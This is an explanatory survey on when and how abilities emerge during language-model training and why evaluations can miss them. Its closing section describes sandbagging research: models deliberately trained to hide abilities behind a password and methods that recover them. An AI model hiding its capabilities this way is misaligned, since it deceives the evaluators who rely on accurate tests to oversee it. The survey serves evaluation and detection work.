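False alarms were central to the test in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). Another measure that needed no knowledge of the solution had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test, it raised alarms in runs that could not generalize, and it turned out to be responding largely to the experimenter's changes to training. The total size of the weights, which an evaluator can always compute, gave useful warning in ordinary runs but none when Howe held it fixed at unusual values.

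Howe had more success with induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. A network usually needs an attention head that attends to the previous token before it can do this. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, this head formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15% of training. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed a forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the head formed, and tested it on new runs. The forecast was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language.

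Halving the learning rate or the batch size broke this rule by making the gap between the warning and induction about 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule, in which induction arrives at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, held across 80 runs and then in all five new ones.

Howe also designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. In that language, the alarm sounded in all ten runs where induction could not form. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in the network's behavior. Both versions depend on earlier research that identified the previous-token head as a step toward induction. An evaluator would not know which precursor to monitor if no one had yet worked out how an ability works in a trained model.

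## What checkpoints of language models show

Some developers of open language models publish checkpoints from throughout training as well as the final weights. By testing these checkpoints in sequence, researchers can find out roughly when an ability appeared in a model that learned from ordinary text. Researchers often use two families of models for this work. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, and the Allen Institute for AI trained the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters (1B and 7B) on about 4 trillion tokens.

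### Induction heads

The best-documented sudden change in language models concerns in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The gap was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and remained there. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, in geometric mean. The final gap was about the same in models of very different sizes.

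Induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence, formed in the same window. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursley" recurs, the models became much better at completing that name. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a standard one-layer model can't form one, and the one-layer models showed no jump in in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that every head could use the preceding token directly, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers didn't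 remove induction heads from them and had only about fifteen points in training to compare.

The change appears as a small bump in the average loss, the only one in the whole run. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, for example, would affect the same curve far too little to see. In the large models, the bump came 1–2% of the way through training, so a finished model will be well past this plateau when anyone evaluates it.

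### Grammar and facts

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found an early jump in a different type of model, the masked language model BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They trained the standard 12-layer version from three random seeds and analyzed checkpoints up to step 300,000 of a planned million. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, or 2–3% of the way through the planned run. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so the drop came after 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens.

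Two changes happened during the drop. Some attention heads suddenly began to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's accuracy rose on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair of similar ones. Both changes were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues measured them with continuous scores.

They then added a penalty for attention between grammatically linked words. Models penalized throughout training didn't acquire the harder grammatical abilities. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps did no harm and temporarily improved the model. But from about step 6,000, the penalized models began reducing the loss in another way, and if the penalty continued beyond that point, grammatical attention stayed blocked long after the penalty ended. What happens during a plateau can therefore affect both whether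 and when a later ability develops.

Language models can also plateau when learning facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on artificial biographies, each giving six facts about an invented person, such as birthplace and employer. The model quickly learned how common each answer was. The loss then plateaued at the best level achievable from these overall frequencies alone, without any information about individuals. The model began to learn facts about specific people, such as where each was born, only after this plateau.

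During the plateau, the model learned to attend to a person's name when predicting a fact about them. When the researchers trained a new model from scratch using the attention patterns of a model that had finished the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because early in training attention shifts from the name to the words that indicate the type of fact. Someone who tracked attention to the name as a measure of progress would have seen it fall before it rose.

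The training text contained only biographies, so the experiment does not provide a token count for a model trained on web text. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that individual tasks within ordinary text have similar plateaus whenever forming a new circuit (a group of model parts that work together) is the main bottleneck.

### Collapsed representations at the start of training

Gopalani and Hu checked whether language models also show the repetition and near-parallel hidden states they had seen in small transformers. They gave early checkpoints 100 easy science questions, had each model generate eight tokens per question, and compared the hidden states. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the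 similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and about 0.43 at step 600. These steps correspond to roughly 0.6 and 2.5 billion tokens, so the hidden states had mostly stopped being near-parallel within the first 0.1% of training.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse in a measure of how many directions the representations effectively use. It examined 154 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and 72 of Pythia-2.8B. The measure fell 50–90% by steps 32 to 256 and then partly recovered. In the 2.8B model, this happened roughly 49,000 steps, or about a third of the whole run, before the behavior under study emerged.

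These observations show that language models begin training in much the same way as small transformers on artificial tasks. But an evaluator can't use a collapse to predict which models will later acquire an ability, because all the Pythia models collapsed, including one with 14 million parameters that never learns to do much. Gopalani and Hu also did not test whether models collapse again before acquiring each later ability.

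### A similar order in different models

Abilities appear in a similar order even in models from different developers. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. The models came from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Pythia families and from LLM360, another project that publishes its checkpoints. For each model, the researchers used about 20 checkpoints, covering at most the first trillion training tokens, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80%.

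Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, followed by forming plurals and similar word changes, and then translation. Many harder tasks came last. The rank correlation between two models' orders, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Tasks that a model had not learned by the end were tied for last place, so the correlation also reflects how much the models overlapped in which tasks they failed to learn.

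The agreement depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. The average correlation fell to 0.50 when the researchers instead recorded the point at which each model reached 80% of its own best score. A weak model can reach 80% of a low best score early without being able to do the task.

Some tasks combined two others, such as translating a word and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either part. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in 3 before both. Prerequisites are therefore a useful guide to the order in which tasks appear, though a model that fails one part of a task can occasionally pass the whole.

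The researchers also predicted the learning curve of a held-out combined task from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions explained 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model. But they extracted each task's representation only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method can reconstruct how a model learned a task it can already do, but can't forecast an ability that no available model has.

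*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also found stages, in a single task. It tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, from 21 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and five of OLMo-2 7B, from 42 billion to 3.9 trillion. The model had to give the right label from those in the prompt. If a label occurred twice, both models copied it from the first checkpoint on. If every label occurred only once, the 1B model at first gave a label anyway on 18 to 22 of 30 prompts, but at its last three checkpoints it did so on only 1 to 5. It learned to withhold a label between 315 and 839 billion tokens, whereas the 7B model mostly withheld one by 42 billion. The 1B model never reached the last stage, which was to find the right label by its class.

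This study has only six checkpoints, so it shows roughly when the change happened but not how sudden it was. The 1B model was trained on more than 500 billion tokens between the checkpoints before and after the change, and its behavior could have changed gradually throughout.

### Abilities that disappear again

A test of the final checkpoint could also miss an ability that the model gained and later lost. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, lists in-context learning among the strategies that can be transient. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, however, in-context learning stayed at the same level after it appeared. When Baherwani and colleagues searched through Pythia checkpoints, they assumed that a model keeps giving the right answer once it has given it, and their checks supported this.

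Temporary dips in ability are better documented than permanent losses. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes instabilities in the learning curves of Pythia-12B and OLMo-2 13B. An evaluator who tests a single checkpoint could happen to choose one during such a dip, and testing a few neighboring checkpoints would reveal it. None of these studies documents a language model that permanently lost an ability during ordinary pretraining.

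### Early and late plateaus

Only a plateau that is still in progress near the end of training can mislead someone who tests the finished model. The table compares the changes that can be dated from the studies.

| Model | Ability | Tokens at onset | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models of Olsson and colleagues | in-context learning | 2.5–5 billion | 1–2% |
| BERT | judging grammar | 2.6–3.9 billion | 2–3% |
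| OLMo-2 7B | withholding a label | by 42 billion | at most about 1% |
| OLMo-2 1B | withholding a label | 315–839 billion | 8–21% |
| OLMo-2 1B | finding a label by class | not by 4 trillion | never |

The famous plateaus all end early in training. Researchers know them well partly because the abilities involved are so widely useful that they affect the average loss. That usefulness probably also helps models learn them quickly.

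The best evidence for late onsets comes from the small Pythia models studied by Baherwani and colleagues, which had 14 to 410 million parameters and 154 checkpoints per run. All runs with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but some smaller ones still failed at the final checkpoint. In a harder test, models had to identify which of two people in a sentence had received something. Even for models about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), it was common for most runs to end without this ability.

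If onsets are spread over the whole run and some runs end without one, longer training would probably have produced a few more onsets. Nobody has checked this by training the failed runs past step 143,000. It is also uncertain whether longer training would have helped the 1B model that never found labels by class, or the models in the 91-task study that had not learned some tasks by the last checkpoint tested. That study covers all of Pythia's training but only about the first quarter of OLMo-2 1B's, so OLMo-2 1B may have learned some of the missing tasks later in the same run.

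When an ability appeared in the Pythia runs, the probability of the correct token usually jumped between two neighboring checkpoints, 1,000 steps or about 2 billion tokens apart. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the jump by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. The rest of the earlier model could already do its part of the task, so the model failed mainly because it didn't attend to the right tokens.

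Each of these tests used a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, though the model used many of the same attention heads for them. A benchmark score can therefore fail to show such jumps, as the average loss does.

All these dates also depend on how researchers bring the ability out. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether eight checkpoints of Pythia-12B could produce 40 different writing systems. At the first checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, prompting brought out none of them. A small amount of fine-tuning brought out 39 or 40 at every checkpoint. Adding a fixed vector inside the model, a more limited intervention, started to work after about 50 times as many tokens. The paper concludes that fine-tuning can succeed early because it adds something the model still lacks, so its success doesn't show that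 the ability was already there.

### Onset and training loss

Tokens and steps are awkward units for comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model usually learns more from the same text. Du and colleagues proposed using the training loss instead. They found that models with the same loss performed alike even if they had trained on different amounts of data. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, their models scored at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also found thresholds on three other tests, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese version of GSM8K.

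Du and colleagues kept the training text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the architecture fixed, and their thresholds hold only under those conditions. If another tokenizer split the same text into 20% more tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well overall would have an average loss per token of 1.83 instead of 2.2. A threshold is also useless for forecasting until some model has crossed it, because, according to Du and colleagues, the trend among models with higher losses can't predict these abilities.

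Later results suggest that when a model learns an ability depends on more than its loss. Training runs that differ only in their random seed usually have almost the same loss, yet the Pythia runs learned the repetition task at widely different times. The transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied acquired in-context learning in the same window of tokens whatever their size, though larger models would normally have had a lower loss by then. Loss may predict performance on broad exams, which average over many abilities, better than it predicts one narrow ability. None of the later checkpoint studies described here tested whether the thresholds Du and colleagues reported hold in Pythia or OLMo.

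### How the timing compares with the theory

Theory predicts that a plateau's length depends on the input dimension, the starting weights, how often the training data requires the skill, and the structure of the task. The evidence from language models is strongest for the last two factors.

In the biography experiment, the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people, each appears half as often, so the model needed to see each person about the same number of times before the plateau ended, regardless of how many people there were. This fits the theories in which the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

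Zucchet and colleagues also made some people appear more often than others, with the frequency of the i-th most common person proportional to i^(−α). This shortened the plateau for everyone, because the model could learn the shared recall mechanism from the common cases. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person appears in about 1% of biographies, roughly 700 times as often as under an even distribution. After the plateau, the model took longer to learn about rare people. The frequency of a rare fact therefore affects how soon the model learns it, but is a poor guide to the length of the plateau.

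*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the point at which induction heads emerge in ordinary pretraining varies with how often pairs of neighboring tokens recur in the training text.

The one-layer models never acquired induction heads, and a change of architecture made the onset earlier. These results show that timing depends on how many steps a mechanism has to combine. Models also usually learn simple tasks before tasks that combine them, which also suggests this. The information exponent measures a different kind of task structure, namely how weak the initial signal is. None of these studies estimated an information exponent for an ability in natural language, so they can't test the d^(k−1) law.

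The dimension d in the theory has no exact counterpart in a language model, and none of the studies changed the number of coordinates per token while holding everything else fixed. Comparing models of different widths doesn't isolate its effect, because a wider model has more coordinates to search, which should lengthen a plateau, but also more heads and hidden units, which should shorten it. Larger Pythia models learned earlier on average, and in the biography experiment the data mattered more than model size.

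Context length is easier to vary. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyzed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would quadruple the time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that in real pretraining, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens when contexts are longer. A longer context in real text puts more tokens, and probably more useful repetition, into each step.

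Batch size has the same double effect, since models trained with larger batches formed induction heads after fewer steps but more tokens. Counting tokens therefore doesn't fully correct for batch size, although in the theory of a single hidden direction, counting examples does until batches become too large.

**Starting weights.** None of these studies varied the scale of a language model's initial weights, so they don't test the theory's predictions about that scale. The spread between random seeds in the small Pythia models fits the idea that a lucky start shortens the search. But BERT's loss dropped at about the same time in all three runs, and the biography results varied little across five seeds. Chance may matter less for abilities that help with a large share of the training text.

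Baherwani and colleagues also tested a better starting point by training 160-million-parameter models on a small amount of artificial data before ordinary training. The data was either strings of nested brackets or patterns of colored cells. With either kind, the models learned to complete a repeated word earlier, even counting the extra tokens, but they did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list earlier. This is weak evidence, with only four seeds per condition, but it agrees with the theory that a head start helps only if it includes features that the new task needs.

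## Whether a sudden gain comes from the model or from the scoring

The best-known claims of sudden gains compare models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their graphs show scores near chance over a wide range of sizes, then a steep rise that could not be predicted by extending the flat part. On MMLU, for instance, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

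One of their examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later model of the same general design, beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

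Wei and colleagues also noted that many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, so the score in such a graph can stay at zero while the answers steadily improve.

### How exact-match scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this weakness into a general explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and a test counts the answer only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent,

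exact-match score = p^L

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score | Expected passes on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from row to row, but the exact-match score starts near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would score exactly zero about 91% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from a single training run, so exact-match scoring can also make the run appear to plateau.

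Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

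"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had marked there occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This suggests that the scoring may explain many of the jumps, though the percentage partly depends on how many tests use those two rules.

The formula also helps interpret the three-digit addition scores quoted earlier, which were 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. These figures rise much more gently than the original scores and start above the 10% expected from guessing a digit. But accuracy per digit still doubles between the 6 and 13 billion parameter models, so exact-match scoring explains much,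 though not all, of the steepness.

### When only the whole answer counts

Barak, who worked on the sparse-parity experiments, accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion that sudden gains are an illusion. His Windows on Theory essay, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, but someone who needs to know whether the athlete will clear the hurdle needs the second.

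Many real tasks resemble the hurdle. One wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and a program with one wrong line may not run. In the ten-token example, raising the accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the success rate from about one in nine to three in five. If the task is dangerous, that greatly increases the risk, even if the accuracy per token rose smoothly.

A smooth score could still be useful as a warning if evaluators had it in time. Such a score is easy to find for addition, because evaluators can count the correct digits in an answer. But Barak points out that people often don't know how to split a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. Without those parts, they may not know which new tasks a model will be able to do, even if they can forecast its loss precisely.

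Wei and colleagues ran into this difficulty with six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose ordinary scores were flat, but the researchers could not use it to predict the model size at which those scores would rise. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that we can't tell what accuracy a loss of 1.0 on a task corresponds to until someone has measured both on that task.

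### Multiple-choice tests

Exact match can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. But each question is still scored all-or-nothing, and accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.10 to 0.30, but raises that of one wrong option from 0.05 to 0.35. The loss on the correct answer has improved a great deal, but the model now picks the wrong option instead of the correct one.

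Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much the choice of score matters in five model families. For each question in ARC Challenge, a science test, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. With the log probability of the correct answer as the score, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they used the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options, the correlation was that high for only about 40% of questions, and for accuracy the percentage was even lower.

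The Brier score, a common continuous alternative, didn't restore the link. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used it instead of multiple-choice accuracy to score Google's LaMDA models, the jumps seen with accuracy disappeared.

A model's Brier score can fall, however, without the model learning any answers. On a four-option test with the correct letters evenly spread, a model that puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give every option 25%, the score halves to 0.75, though the model is still no better at identifying the correct answer. Du and colleagues found this kind of improvement on MMLU and C-Eval. While the training loss was above 2.2, the Brier score fell but did not get below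 0.75, and the probability of the correct answer stayed at the level of guessing, so these plateaus remain under continuous scoring.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in the losses on single examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a claimed jump persists across different metrics, subsets of questions and prompts, and whether a mechanism explains it. Few studies make all these checks. Most graphs of ability against model size also show only one training run per size, so they don't show how much results vary by chance.

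### Models of the same size that differ

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. The runs at a given size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40.

At many sizes, the runs either handled the longer numbers or mostly failed on them, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks got larger, but the most common result at each size switched abruptly from failure to success. A graph with one run per size would usually show that switch. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line from the same experiment by picking different seeds.

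The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. They also found a real minimum size, since networks with a single layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when depth was fixed, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. An apparent threshold can therefore be far above the smallest size at which a network can learn the skill.

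Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter version did so with only 10%.

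A score of zero is below guessing and means that the model didn't answer with a valid letter. The two groups differed mainly in answer format, so this is weak evidence that knowledge of the exam subjects also depends on the seed. But it shows that a small, discrete skill can determine a benchmark score. The loss on MMLU answers split in the same way, but the training loss, measured over the whole mixture, did not, so nobody could have used the training curves to tell the two groups apart.

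*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found less variation. It compared ten full training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs stood out, both with sudden spikes in training loss. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, even with the data in a fixed order.

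Models with similar average scores can also have different abilities. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, agreement between two seeds on individual answers was about halfway between chance and perfect. With four equally common options, that means the same answer on about 62% of questions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that seeds agree more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, which again suggests that random variation between seeds matters most for abilities a model rarely uses.

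### What one failed run says about the next

Suppose 30% of training runs with a given design learn a dangerous skill. A developer who trains and tests one model has a 70% chance of finding the skill absent. That finding is correct for that set of weights and every copy of it. But another company that uses the same design, or the same developer restarting with a new seed, still has a 30% chance of getting a model with the skill.

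Only more training runs can reveal this risk, because further questions put to the first model all test the same run. If a single run fails, the usual 95% confidence limit rules out only success rates above 95%. Ten failures in ten runs lower the limit to 26%, and 59 failures in 59 runs lower it to 5%. Developers of the largest models train each design once or a few times, so they can't get close to such low limits directly. They could train many smaller versions with different random seeds, but the share of runs that succeed changes with model size.

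Random variation can also look like a threshold. If four model sizes, from smallest to largest, have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of learning a skill, and each is trained once, then in 54% of such experiments every model below some size fails and every model above it passes. The graph shows a clean threshold where none exists, and repeating the experiment may put it somewhere else.

Some runs fail because the network has learned a solution that fits only the training data, not because it is still on a plateau. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition networks until the networks had fully learned the lengths in the training data, so the ones that failed had found a solution that worked only at those lengths. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. With one mixture of data, some seeds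 led to the correct rule and others to the wrong one. Because the wrong rule also fits the training examples, they provide little or no error signal to correct it, so more training of the same kind may not help.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a continuous score based on the correct option's share of the probability. As models grew, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on the hardest fell before they rose. The two trends roughly cancelled until models reached the size at which the overall score began to rise sharply.

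One of the hardest questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the word "doesn't" in the question. Models that had learned some physics but overlooked the negation therefore did worse than models that guessed.

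The sorting may account for part of the pattern. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by how well the models below the take-off point did on each question. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly and somewhat larger ones become confident in guesses unrelated to the correct answers. Some of these guesses will happen to be right, and those questions will count as easy. The easy group would then seem to improve and the hard group to get worse, even though no model had learned any answers. Sorting the questions with one set of models and measuring the trends with another would separate this effect from real learning.

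Wu and Lo also used the separate trends to forecast the rise. They fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the take-off point, and averaged the two. On MMLU and two BIG-Bench tests, this forecast came closer to the later scores than a single S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy. But they had located the take-off point by eye from the full graph and chosen the type of each curve to suit shapes they had already seen, which an evaluator with only the small models could not have done.

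### Measuring very low success rates

If a model writes its own answers and a program can check them, evaluators can find rare successes by letting it try many times. Hu and colleagues call their version PassUntil. It samples answers to a question until one or two pass and divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. The number of attempts needed depends on the true success rate:

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts for one success | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one |
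|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The first model in the ten-token example, with a success rate of about 0.1%, would therefore need around a thousand attempts per success. The attempts in the middle column are enough to detect an ability, but estimating its success rate to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, and so a hundred times as many attempts.

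Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their low success rates using up to 100,000 attempts per question. They used the trend to predict the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted 5.99% and the model scored 5.99%. Their other predictions were less exact. On a test of guessing films from emoji, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%. At that rate, an ordinary test with a few hundred questions might have recorded no successes.

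The trend was harder to use on eight tasks that require a model to learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster with size than the formula predicted, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, sampling revealed improvement with size across most of the models, but one or two of the smallest never succeeded within the cap.

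A model that hasn't begun to learn a skill can still occasionally succeed by chance. Picking five digits at random gives the right answer to a five-digit sum once in 100,000 attempts, which is the lowest success rate PassUntil can normally detect. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words because a model could produce those titles by chance. Their method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time.

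An average success rate of 1% can mean that a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, or that it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model would solve about 63% of the problems at least once, while the second would still solve 1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ways to estimate from fewer samples how many problems a model would solve with more attempts, by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual problems.

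Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce an unwanted behavior and track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. These forecasts apply to heavier use of the same weights and don't predict what further training would add.

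### Which flat curves better scoring would expose

Better scoring helps most when a task has many steps, the model already gets each step right some of the time, and the test gives credit only for completing the whole task. If evaluators know the steps, they can detect this progress by giving partial credit. Otherwise, they can detect it by sampling repeatedly, as long as the success rate is above roughly one in 100,000. Detecting such low rates also matters for later training, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds.

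The number of questions on a multiple-choice test limits how small an improvement evaluators can detect. Distinguishing 26% accuracy from 25% takes about 7,500 questions, and distinguishing 25.1% from 25% takes about 750,000. The full MMLU has enough questions to detect a gain of about 0.7 percentage points. When Du and colleagues' models stayed at 25%, any real knowledge of the answers therefore probably raised their accuracy by less than that, and the continuous scores didn't show any such knowledge either.

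Some plateaus would stay flat under any practical method of scoring the answers. In the sparse-parity task, knowing only some of the relevant bits does not improve the score. For the single hidden direction with k = 3 in 10,000 dimensions, an evaluator would need at least a million test examples to distinguish the loss nine-tenths of the way through the plateau from the loss at the start.

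## Whether further training reveals abilities that a test missed

The most direct check on a negative result is to train the failing model further and test it again. If the score rises, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have taught the model a new one. Evaluators need a control to tell which happened. The answer also affects how much training they have to plan for, since recovering a fully learned skill can be far quicker than learning one from scratch.

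### Abilities hidden on purpose

In the cleanest experiments, researchers first hide an ability themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without the password. Its score with the password was the control, since it showed how much ability there was to recover.

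Recovery took very little training data. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on four good solutions worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 512, and a single one was often enough, though the researchers repeated the examples many times. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole solution. Solutions from a weaker model raised the locked model's performance above the weaker model's, but did not restore the locked model's full ability, however many were used. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts instead of giving it solutions to copy, recovered most of the performance if the model had first been trained on reasonably good examples, and was less reliable otherwise.

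Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, matched fine-tuning at recovering hidden abilities without changing any weights. In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they moved the model's internal activity along one direction to about where it is when the model answers honestly. This closed 94–101% of the gap between the model's score when it hid its ability and its score when it answered honestly. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. An intervention this small can't have taught the models the answers, so they must have known them already. Accuracy didn't rise until the adjustment crossed a threshold, so a slightly weaker adjustment would have looked like a failure.

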